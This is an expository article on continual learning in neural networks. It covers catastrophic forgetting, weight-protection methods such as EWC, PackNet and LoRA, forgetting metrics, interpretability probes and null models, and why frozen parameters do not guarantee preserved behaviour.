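# Testing whether protected parameters keep meaningful structure in continual learning

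## Continual learning, parameter protection and the question of what is kept

Continual learning is the training of one neural network on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the tasks usually share them. Training on a new task therefore changes weights that earlier tasks depend on, and performance on those tasks tends to collapse, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Many remedies protect parameters by estimating which weights matter for the earlier tasks, then freezing those weights or penalizing changes to them. These methods often keep scores on earlier tasks high, but test scores alone cannot show whether the network has also kept what it learned, meaning the patterns it detected and the way it used them.

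### Catastrophic forgetting

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) includes a small demonstration of forgetting using MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In each task, the network must name digits after one fixed random shuffle of the pixels, and each task uses a different shuffle. The tasks are equally hard, but each needs its own solution. The researchers trained a network on tasks A, B and C in turn by ordinary gradient descent, which makes many small weight changes that each reduce the error on the current examples. Accuracy on A fell once training on B began, and fell further with more training and more tasks.

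*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that the same network can learn tasks A and B well if their examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. When the network is trained on A and then on B, the updates in the second stage are based only on the error on B, which does not measure the damage to A. The review also notes that the severity of forgetting was a surprise. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues had guessed that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, but McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found drastic losses even after brief training on the new data.

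Language models have the same problem. According to the theoretical analysis in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a pre-trained model that trains further on new text without any countermeasure learns the new facts quickly and loses the old ones. In this analysis, the model's attention patterns, which govern how much each word draws on the others, survive from the first round of training. So some learned structure can persist even when the model loses the performance it supported.

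### Penalties on moving weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty to the error that training on task B tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the error, or loss, on task B alone. $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta_i^*$ is its value in the checkpoint, the copy of the network saved when training on A ended. $F_i$ is the importance score of that weight. The researcher chooses the constant $\lambda$, which sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with stiffness proportional to $F_i$.

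Suppose two weights have $F = 4$ and $F = 0.01$, with $\lambda = 100$, and each moves by 0.1. The first adds $50 \times 4 \times 0.01 = 2$ to the penalty, and the second adds $50 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.005$. The second weight would have to move by 2, twenty times as far, to add as much as the first. Training on B therefore mostly changes weights with low scores.

The score comes from the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sharply a model's predictions respond to a parameter:

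$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*}\right)^2\right]$$

The formula takes inputs $x$ from the old task, draws labels $y$ from the network's own predictions, and averages the squared rate at which the log-probability of those labels changes as the weight changes. (A common shortcut uses the training labels instead.) The formula has no term for whether the predictions are right, so a weight that drives a confident mistake can score as high as one that drives a correct answer.

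The justification for EWC is Bayesian. Once the network has learned A, a probability distribution over the possible values of the weights captures everything that A's data implies about them. That distribution is intractable, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*$, narrow for weights with high $F_i$ and wide for the rest, and treats the weights as independent. There is reason to hope that a good solution for B lies near $\theta^*$, because modern networks are so large that many different settings of the weights give the same performance, and one of them is likely to be close.

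Kirkpatrick and colleagues also ran a control with the same penalty on every weight. Task A then degraded much less than under plain training, but the network could not learn B properly. This illustrates the stability-plasticity dilemma, since holding every weight still prevents forgetting but hinders new learning. When the penalty used Fisher scores instead, the network learned B without forgetting A, so it mattered which weights were protected.

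Other methods keep the quadratic penalty but change how they score each weight. Synaptic intelligence (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017, *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*) scores a weight by its share of the fall in loss during training. At each step it multiplies the slope of the loss by the change in the weight. It sums these products over the whole run and divides the total by the squared distance the weight travelled, plus a small constant. EWC, by contrast, computes its score only at the end of a task. Memory aware synapses (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017, *Memory Aware Synapses*) ignores the loss and measures how much the network's output shifts when a weight shifts, averaged over inputs. This needs no labels, so it can be computed on any data the network receives in use. A weight's importance can be computed with any of these three methods without establishing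 what the weight helps to represent.

### Freezing, adapters, replay and distillation

A stricter form of protection freezes weights outright. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) does this in rounds. It trains a network on a task, sets the smallest 50 or 75 per cent of the weights in each layer to zero, briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover accuracy, then freezes them permanently. The next task trains only the freed weights, though it can also use the frozen ones. A stored mask records which weights belong to which task, and the network must be told which task it faces at test time so that it can switch on the right set. In experiments on a network first trained on ImageNet, a large photo-classification dataset, pruning 75 per cent of the weights raised the error from 28.42 to 30.87 per cent. Adding tasks on birds, cars and flowers after that did not change the ImageNet error.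 Progressive neural networks, an earlier method, freeze the whole network and add a new one beside it for each task, with connections from old layers to new, so the total size keeps growing.

Work on large pre-trained models often uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $AB$, the product of two thin matrices. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, while two factors of rank 10 have only 20,000 in total. Giving every task its own adapter keeps the tasks separate, but storage grows with the number of tasks. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, instead trained one shared adapter under an EWC penalty and merged it into the main weights after each task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that they split into ten tasks, final average accuracy was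 79.09 per cent with plain fine-tuning, 82.99 with LoRA alone and 87.91 with LoRA plus EWC. Training on all tasks at once, the usual upper bound, gave 92.82. The EWC penalty therefore still improves accuracy on current architectures, but the result remains about five points below training on all tasks at once.

Replay stores some old examples, or generates substitutes, and mixes them into later training without protecting any weights. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) calls it the most popular strategy, in a field that still tests mainly on image classification. For language models, *MSSR* (2026) argues that replay is more practical because it needs only data, whereas penalties need reliable importance scores for billions of weights. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduces GEM, which uses stored examples to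 constrain updates. Before each update, GEM checks whether the proposed step would raise the loss on any earlier task's examples, and if so, it substitutes the nearest step that would not.

In continual learning, distillation trains a network to imitate the outputs of its earlier version. In *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016), the researcher first runs the old network on the new task's images and records its outputs for the old task's categories. The researcher then trains the network both to answer correctly on the new task and to reproduce the recorded outputs. This requires no old data, but the new images may represent the old task poorly. In Mallya and Lazebnik's comparison, the method ended with an ImageNet error of 39.23 per cent. According to *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (2026), EWC's weight penalty restrains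 parameters, whereas distillation restrains predictions or intermediate activations. Under distillation, the weights can change in any way that keeps those roughly the same.

### Average accuracy and backward transfer

Two numbers from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato have become common currency. Let $R_{j,i}$ be the test accuracy on task $i$ just after the network has finished training on task $j$, in a sequence of $T$ tasks. Then

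$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}, \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Average accuracy (ACC) is the mean score over all tasks after training on all of them. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in each earlier task's score since the network learned it. Suppose a network scores 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 on tasks A, B and C just after learning each, and 0.80, 0.90 and 0.96 at the end. Its ACC is about 0.89, and its BWT is the mean of −0.18 and −0.07, or −0.125. A negative BWT means forgetting, and a positive BWT means that later training improved scores on earlier tasks.

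The researchers' results on twenty tasks of rotated MNIST digits, with five passes through each task's data, show why one needs both numbers:

| Training | ACC | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| One network, tasks in order, no protection | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| EWC | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| A separate small network for each task | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GEM | 0.89 | −0.02 |

The separate networks forget nothing because no later task changes them, but their final accuracy is far below GEM's. BWT compares a network only with its own earlier performance, so a network that never did better than guessing on an old task would also score zero, which indicates no forgetting. BWT is still used for language models, for instance in *FOREVER* (2026), a study of when to replay old data.

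### Features and the tools for finding them

Both measures are based on the network's outputs. Studying what a network has kept internally requires a way to describe its representation, the activations that a layer produces in response to inputs. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) object that studies of forgetting often examine only performance or the last layer. They set out the usual working assumption that a feature, a pattern in the input that the network encodes, such as a curved edge, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A layer's activation is then a weighted sum of these directions, $a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present in input $x$. This assumption is productive, but it may not hold for everything a network computes.

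A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap makes each feature a little noisy to read, and it is one reason a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It also means that researchers can't expect to read a feature off one protected weight.

Work in this area often uses linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on frozen activations to test whether some information, such as a digit's identity, can be read from them. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable, but the network may not use it. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct activations by combining a few active features from a large dictionary of candidate features. Researchers don't need to specify the features in advance, but they must still check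 whether the candidates correspond to anything in the original network.

For years, continual learning and interpretability research had little to do with each other. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on interpreting the insides of networks, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) pointed out that continual learning methods that make certain weights specialise in certain tasks offer a natural way to characterise those weights. They found that research on these methods had not emphasised this use. The study by Masip and colleagues is one sign that this has begun to change.

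### From protected weights to preserved content

Papers on protection readily speak of knowledge. Aljundi and colleagues, for example, describe their penalty as preventing "important knowledge related to previous tasks from being overwritten". What the experiments mostly report is accuracy, which is fair enough where accuracy is all that anyone wants. The stronger reading needs an argument, roughly this one:

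1. The method found the weights that matter for the old task.
2. Those weights stayed at or near their old values.
3. Scores on the old task stayed high.
4. Therefore the network preserved the content it had learned.

Evidence for the first premise has to come from perturbing weights and measuring the effect on performance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this with a network that played an Atari game. Noise that spared the weights with high Fisher scores reduced performance less than uniform noise did, but noise confined to directions that were irrelevant according to those scores also reduced it. The second premise can be checked by subtracting the checkpoint weights from the current weights. It holds by construction for frozen weights and to varying degrees for weights under a penalty. ACC and BWT provide evidence about the third premise for inputs that resemble the old test set.

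None of this yet establishes the conclusion, partly because "content" is ambiguous. If it means decodable information, the researcher needs to compare a probe's score on the network with its score on a null model, a network that never learned the task. If it means the same features, the researcher has to match features in the checkpoint with those in the final network. If it means features the network causally uses, the test is an intervention that removes or alters a feature to see whether answers on the old task change. If it means that the network still generalises as its trainers intended, the test needs inputs on which the intended rule and a simpler rule give different answers.

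Protecting important parameters can preserve accuracy on an old task without preserving meaningful structure. Suppose that every 7 in task A's training and test images has a faint smudge in one corner, and the network learns to look for the smudge. The weights that detect it get high importance scores, EWC holds them in place, and accuracy on the old test set doesn't change. The network has preserved what it learned about 7s, but it learned only to detect the smudge. Testing it on 7s without the smudge would reveal this.

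## What "meaningful" and "arbitrary" structure can mean

The smudge detector is something the network learned, kept and used, and a person who looked at the images that activate it could probably work out what it detects. Whether it counts as meaningful depends on the sense of the word. At least four matter here:

- A structure is *informative* about a task if knowing its activity on an input helps to predict the correct label.
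- It is *coherent* if a person can describe in a phrase what the inputs that activate it have in common.
- It is *used* if changing it inside the network changes the network's answers.
- It *supports the intended generalisation* if answers that draw on it stay correct on inputs where the trainers' intended rule and some simpler rule disagree.

"Arbitrary" means not meaningful, in whichever sense of "meaningful" the speaker has in mind, so the same structure can be arbitrary in one sense and meaningful in another. The smudge detector, for example, is coherent, used, and informative on the old test set, but it does not generalise.

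Masip and colleagues give two formulas that separate being informative from being used, in a toy model whose output is a weighted sum of features:

$$\beta_i = \mathbb{E}_x[\,y(x)\,f_i(x)\,], \qquad \gamma_i = w^\top \phi_i, \qquad \hat{y}(x) = \sum_i \gamma_i f_i(x)$$

Here $y(x)$ is the correct label, and $w$ is the vector that reads the output $\hat{y}$ from the layer. $\beta_i$ measures how well feature $i$ predicts the label, and $\gamma_i$ measures how heavily the output relies on it. Deleting feature $i$ changes the output by exactly $\gamma_i f_i(x)$. Suppose two features are always equal, but the layer encodes them in separate directions. They then have the same $\beta$. If one has $\gamma = 1$ and the other has $\gamma = 0$, deleting the second doesn't change the output, however well it predicts the label. Deep networks have no formula this simple, so researchers have to intervene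 on the network to find out which features it uses.

Each of the four properties can also occur alone. In a network that classifies digits, a random mixture of pixels may correlate with whether the image is a 7, which makes it informative, but nobody can describe the mixture, later layers ignore it, and the correlation disappears with another person's handwriting. A unit that responds to a library stamp in the margin is coherent, but it has none of the other properties if the stamp appears equally often on every digit and later layers ignore the unit. Another mixture of pixels may respond to forty training images with mistyped labels and push the output towards those labels. The network uses this mixture, but it is incoherent and predicts nothing about new images.

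Generalisation is the hardest property to isolate. Suppose a signal tracks a slight lens distortion that people have no word for. If every image in task A comes from one camera, the signal is constant, so it carries no information about the labels and later layers have no use for it. Once images arrive from a second camera, a classifier could use the signal to correct for the distortion.

### What networks learn from random labels

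Training on random labels produces structure that a network uses but that has no connection to the categories in the images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, which stayed fixed throughout training. A small version of Inception, an image classifier, with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images and 9.78 per cent on the test images, where guessing gives 10. With true labels and the same settings, including the learning-rate schedule, it reached 100 and 85.75 per cent. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

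The researchers also replaced the photographs with random noise, and the networks fitted the noise too. The loss began to fall sooner than with randomly labelled photographs. The researchers suggest this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes them easier to sort into arbitrary groups.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that these results show that deep networks' capacity to fit data does not explain why they generalise, not that they cannot generalise. The results also matter for parameter protection, because some weights in the random-label network carry the memorised pairs of image and label. Damage to those weights would lower training accuracy, just as damage to a real category detector would. A weight can therefore affect training accuracy without having anything to do with the labelled concept.

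*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network trained on random labels can learn more than memorised image-label pairs. The researchers trained VGG16, a deep image classifier, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 different images. The second stage went faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were real or random. Training also enlarges the weights, which can act like a higher learning rate, so the researchers shrank them back to their original overall size before the second stage. Much of the gain remained.

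Their explanation starts in the first layer. Small patches of photographs vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others, because neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together. These directions are the eigenvectors of the patches' covariance matrix, $\Sigma_x$. Maennel and colleagues proved that if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the initial weights have no preferred direction, then after training on random labels the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights, $\Sigma_w$, is aligned with $\Sigma_x$, which usually means that the two matrices have the same eigenvectors. The proof uses symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the initial weights have a preferred direction, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the images. The researchers then measured approximate alignment on real photographs, with both random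 and true labels.

To test whether alignment caused the speed-up, the researchers replaced the trained filters of a small network with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. This recovered almost all of the speed-up. The useful structure therefore belonged to the filters as a group, and the researchers note that it is hard to see in any single filter. Someone inspecting protected weights one at a time would probably miss it.

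The later layers behaved differently. Pre-training on random labels slowed the second stage when the initial scale and the number of random classes were changed. Many units in the later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding soon after the switch to new images, which left less of the network available for learning. Wider networks suffered less from this. In the VGG16 experiment where pre-training on random labels sped up learning, the final test accuracy on real labels was still lower than after training from scratch.

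Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) found a less favourable result in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST digits with random labels, then fitted a new classifier for the true digits to the hidden layer's activations. A hidden layer with untrained random weights consistently gave better test accuracy than one trained on random labels, although the gap narrowed in larger networks. This need not contradict Maennel and colleagues, who measured the speed of further training and found the benefit in early layers. In a network with one hidden layer, the same weights must both learn the image statistics and memorise the labels.

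Random-label networks also differ from ordinary ones in their weights. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the inner layers have low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. A low-rank layer responds to only a few directions in its input. The work suggests that the weights come to reflect structure shared by images in a true class, which images in a random class lack.

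### Four hard cases

Suppose a researcher trains a network on random-label CIFAR-10 as task A, then applies EWC during task B. Fisher scores don't depend on whether predictions are right, so they can be high for the weights that carry the memorised pairs. If the protection works, the network should keep predicting the random labels it memorised, such as "truck" for a picture of a frog, and its accuracy on task A's training images should stay near 100 per cent. Test accuracy was at chance before task B and should stay there, so BWT should be about zero. The network still uses the preserved structure, but that structure is informative only about an arbitrary list, because the labels followed no rule that could generalise. The mapping from images to labels is arbitrary, but the first layer probably stays aligned with the statistics of photographs.

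A frozen, untrained network raises the opposite problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions in photographs. The paper ran a similar test in AI by passing 300 film reviews through a version of BERT, a language model, with purely random weights. A simple probe on the activations predicted whether a review was positive with better than trivial accuracy, because positive and negative reviews contain different words and random layers scramble that difference without erasing it. If this network is frozen, its weights never change and its probe score never falls, so both measures show perfect retention even though the network was never trained.

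The random network's activations are informative, although training contributed nothing to them. A network with an output layer trained on frozen random features uses those features and may generalise well. Umar and colleagues point out that a sufficiently wide random layer can support a solution to practically any classification problem. Unlearned structure can therefore be meaningful, and a probe on an untrained network is evidence only about whether structure was learned. The section on probes discusses how to judge probe scores against such baselines.

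Permuting a network's hidden units separates content from the place where the network stores it. Take a network that computes $\hat{y} = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the units, and apply it to both the incoming and the outgoing weights:

$$W_2P^\top\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

Every answer stays the same if the researcher reorders a layer's hidden units along with both their incoming and outgoing weights. If two units had incoming weights (3, 0) and (0, 3), swapping them changes all four numbers by 3. With $\lambda = 1$ and every Fisher score equal to 1, the EWC penalty on those four weights is 18, although the network has lost nothing in any of the four senses. If the researcher reorders only the incoming weights, the layer still contains the same features and a newly trained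 probe can read them just as well, but the network no longer uses them correctly because the output layer takes each one from the wrong unit.

Some measures that compare whole representations are unaffected by the order of the units. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, and it gives a layer and its permuted copy a perfect 1. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) tested other weight changes that preserve the network's function and found scores of 0.90 to 0.94. A network compared with its own random initialisation scored 0.01 to 0.06.

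The remaining hard case is a feature that predicts well but that nobody can name. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studied adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people barely notice but that make a network give the wrong answer. In one experiment, the researchers altered training images until an existing classifier assigned them to a different class, then relabelled the images with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still did well on ordinary photographs. It must have learned from patterns in the alterations, which the researchers call non-robust features because small changes to an image can destroy them.

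Networks use non-robust features, which are informative and generalise to new photographs from the same source. But these features don't support the *intended* generalisation if the trainers wanted the rule to survive changes that people can't see. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) narrows the original claim by arguing that some adversarial images exploit blind spots in one set of weights rather than any feature of the data. A successful attack is therefore not enough to show that the network learned a predictive feature people can't name.

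### Whether "semantic" only means "legible to us"

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as "noise-like and meaningless to humans". This makes human perception the standard, which is open to question. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, raises the possibility that people overlook these features because human perception is less acute or because the patterns are spread too widely across an image. It asks whether people would use the features in their own categories if they could recognise them. If so, whether a preserved feature counts as "semantic" depends on the observer as much as on the network. It may also depend on how the feature is inspected. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with patterns people do recognise, and that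 adversarial images make them look stranger than they are.

There are also practical reasons to distrust legibility. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuitions from individual examples, and that this has sometimes produced illusory progress. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that people can mentally simulate only a few interacting parts, so a correct account of a network may give them no insight.

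The reply to the objection is that three of the four senses need no human name for the feature. A researcher can measure how well an unnamed direction in the activations predicts the labels, then remove it and count how many answers change. The researcher can also test the network on inputs that separate the intended rule from a shortcut, without knowing what any unit represents. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, work largely in this spirit. They use SAEs to follow candidate features through several continual learning methods, including EWC, and call them "concept proxies", expressly not ground-truth semantic entities. A candidate counts as retained if it remains active often enough on the old task's data, whatever it depicts. (They did still look at the images that most activated selected candidates, to check for shared visual patterns.)

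This reply still relies on human judgement, because someone has to decide that a 7 without a smudge is still a 7. But that person only needs to know the right answer for the input, not understand the network's features. Legibility helps most before the test, because a researcher who recognises the smudge knows at once which images to make. If nobody can name the feature, researchers have no hint of where it will fail. Coherence is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but weak evidence that the preserved content matters to the task.

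### Null models as a working definition of "any structure"

Any network, trained or not, has some structure, and a flexible enough analysis will find it. Researchers therefore need to know what score the analysis gives when the property in question is absent. A null model supplies that score. It keeps as much as possible of the original set-up and removes the one thing that the claim is about. Different null models remove different things, so they can refute different claims:

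| Null model | Claim it can refute | Claim it cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture with random weights | Training produced the information that the analysis found | The network uses this information |
| The network from just before task A | Learning task A created the structure | The structure matters for task A, since the network may rely on features it already had |
| Same importance scores, shuffled among the weights | The method protected the right weights | The protected weights hold meaningful content |
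| Network trained on shuffled labels | The structure depends on the true categories | Training shaped the structure |
| Same network, with the probe or intervention fitted to shuffled labels | The result is specific to the variable that the labels describe | Training produced the structure |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several of these and adds others, such as resetting one block of layers or rotating the activations at random. Some take little compute because they need no retraining. For the test, the researcher runs the same analysis on $B$ null models and counts how many score at least as high as the real network. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so twenty null models are enough to get below 0.05.

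Comparisons with an untrained network are easy to misread because that network lacks everything training contributed. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, calls its random-weight models a "matched reference". Comparing against them shows whether training adds predictive power beyond what the architecture, tokenization and fitted readout already provide, but not which part of the training was responsible. A comparison with the network from just before task A narrows this down by excluding the effects of earlier training, and it is usually more demanding for a pre-trained model.

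Shuffling the importance scores keeps the same mixture of strong and weak protection but assigns it to different weights. If the true scores preserve accuracy better than the shuffled ones, the method has found weights that matter for the old behaviour. The true scores could easily preserve accuracy better in the random-label network too, because the memorised pairs also depend on particular weights.

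Training a network on shuffled labels can show that a measure stays high whatever the network has learned. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) estimates how much the pattern of hidden units that an input switches on or off reveals about its true label. On a synthetic dataset where the maximum is 2.639 bits, a network with 25 units in each of three layers scored 2.535 bits after normal training. After training on shuffled labels, it scored 2.433 bits, although it predicted the true label for only 15.9 per cent of test points. This network divides the inputs so finely that nearby points of the same class share patterns whether or not it has learned the class. With five units per layer, the score fell from 1.949 to 1.411 bits, so the measure better distinguished normal training from training on shuffled labels.

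The same study found that the estimate varied least between training runs where it was most biased. Its standard deviation was 0.148 bits where many points shared each pattern and 0.025 bits where far fewer did. So when a continual learning experiment reports a stable representation, the score may hardly change because the measure has reached its ceiling.

Claims about use need nulls as well, because pushing a network's activations in almost any direction may change its output. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence that named a wrong option as an expert's answer. The sentence often changed the model's answer. The question was whether the model drew on it again when asked to explain the answer. In one model, a direction in the activations encoded the named option very accurately ($R^2 = 0.95$), and altering the activations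 along it shifted the explanation more than altering them along a comparable random direction. That would normally pass for evidence of use. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The relevant quantity is the difference between the two:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention on the variable of interest, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of its matched null. Eftekharizadeh adds that the two interventions must change the activations by similar amounts, since otherwise their effects aren't comparable. The study concludes only that use of the expert's sentence was "not established", because the model might use it through a pathway that the intervention did not reach. A protected feature that fails to beat its null should likewise be considered "not established", because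 the failure undermines the evidence for the claim but does not prove the claim false.

The smudge network could beat every null in the table. It learned its smudge detector from task A, and the detector depends on the true labels because the smudge appears only on 7s. The network uses the detector, and the importance scores correctly identify the detector's weights. Each null removes training, the labels or the choice of weights, but none tests whether the network is detecting the smudge or the digit. That test requires images in which the smudge appears without a 7 or a 7 appears without the smudge.

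## Why fixed parameters do not guarantee preserved behaviour

Asking whether a network kept the digit or the smudge assumes that it kept its old behaviour. Sometimes the only evidence for this is that the protected weights stayed at or near their old values. But a network can change all its answers even when its protected weights stay fixed. Fixed weights are not necessary for preserving behaviour either, since a network can still give the same answers after all its weights have changed.

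### Frozen weights and a changed function

Suppose a network with a single hidden unit computes $y = w_2(w_1x)$, and training on task A ends with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, so that $y = 6x$. A researcher freezes $w_2$, and training on task B then changes $w_1$ to −2. The network now computes $y = -6x$, which has the wrong sign for task A on every nonzero input. The frozen weight is still 3, but the hidden unit it multiplies now has the opposite sign.

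Freezing weights guarantees that the old answers are preserved if it covers every weight that contributes to them. PackNet and progressive networks meet this condition because they don't use the weights trained on later tasks when performing an old task. LoRA with one shared adapter does not meet it, because training the adapter can change the old answers even though the pre-trained weights stay frozen. In an experiment described below, a language model lost about 97 per cent of its previously correct test answers, although none of its original weights had changed.

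### Moved weights and an unchanged function

The swap of hidden units in the previous section shows the opposite case, in which the weights change but the function does not. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, and *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) multiplies these across layers to count the equivalent weight settings, assuming that no two units in a layer have identical weights. Two hidden layers of ten units each give about 13 trillion weight settings that compute the same function.

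Some networks also allow rescaling. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, doesn't change the function. LoRA has a similar freedom, since doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product $AB$ the same. The two factors can therefore move far without changing the network's function.

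Ordinary training is not designed to reorder units, so experiments are needed to show how well movement in the weights tracks change in the function. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, compared the two during training on CIFAR-10. They measured the change in function as the average difference between two networks' outputs on the same inputs. Distance from the starting weights rose along with distance from the starting function, but the ratio between them kept changing. For most of training, the two distances between one pass through the data and the next were negatively correlated, so passes that moved the weights further tended to change the function less.

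They then penalised changes in output on 1,024 stored examples, instead of changes in weights. Over eight tasks made by shuffling MNIST pixels, this preserved performance on the first task better than EWC or retraining on the same stored examples did. It did not beat synaptic intelligence, which penalises changes in weights. Weight change can therefore be a useful proxy for change in output, but researchers have to check it in each setting.

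The direction of movement explains part of the mismatch. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) derives an exact formula for the special case in which a network fits task A perfectly, its features stay fixed, only the weights that read them change, and the loss is squared error:

$$\text{forgetting of A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top \Sigma_A\, \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the weights during task B, and $\Sigma_A$ measures how strongly task A's inputs activate each feature and each pair of features together. Suppose two features are always equal on task A and every entry of $\Sigma_A$ is 1. Changing their weights by (1, −1) causes no forgetting, because the two changes cancel. Changing them by (1, 1) moves the weights just as far but causes forgetting of 2. In a deep network the features change too, so the formula is no longer exact.

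### Restricting each update

If the direction matters, one remedy is to let the weights move but forbid steps that would raise the old loss, as GEM does. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a related rule for language models in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*. The rule computes the gradient $h$ of the loss on a small set of old examples, called the probe. This gradient is the direction in which the probe loss rises fastest. For a small update $u$, the product $h^\top u$ approximates the change in the probe loss. If the product is positive, the rule removes the part of $u$ that lies along $h$, which makes the product zero. Some versions save computation by reusing the same $h$ for several updates.

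Ma and colleagues worked out what this rule leaves uncontrolled. If $L$ is the loss on the old behaviour and training makes $T$ updates, then

$$L(\theta_T) - L(\theta_0) = \sum_{t<T}\left[\,h_t^\top u_t + m_t^\top u_t + s_t^\top u_t + \rho_t\,\right]$$

The rule keeps the first term at or below zero. The second term is probe mismatch, where $m_t$ is the difference between the gradient on the old behaviour as a whole and the gradient on the probe examples. The third is staleness, where $s_t$ is the difference between the probe's gradient at the current weights and the stored gradient $h_t$. The remainder $\rho_t$ arises because the loss is curved, so a straight-line estimate is slightly wrong for any finite step. The last three terms can have either sign, and the rule restricts none of them.

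A two-dimensional counterexample shows how much damage this allows. Let the old loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, half the squared distance from the origin, and let the probe loss be the same, so there is no mismatch between them. Start at $\theta = (1, 0)$, where the loss is 0.5 and $h = (1, 0)$. Each proposed step for the new task points partly outwards and partly sideways. The rule removes the outward part, leaving $(0, a)$. With $a = 0.1$ and eight steps before the rule recomputes $h$, the weights end at $(1, 0.8)$. Every step satisfied $h^\top u = 0$ exactly, yet the loss has risen to $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.64) = 0.82$.

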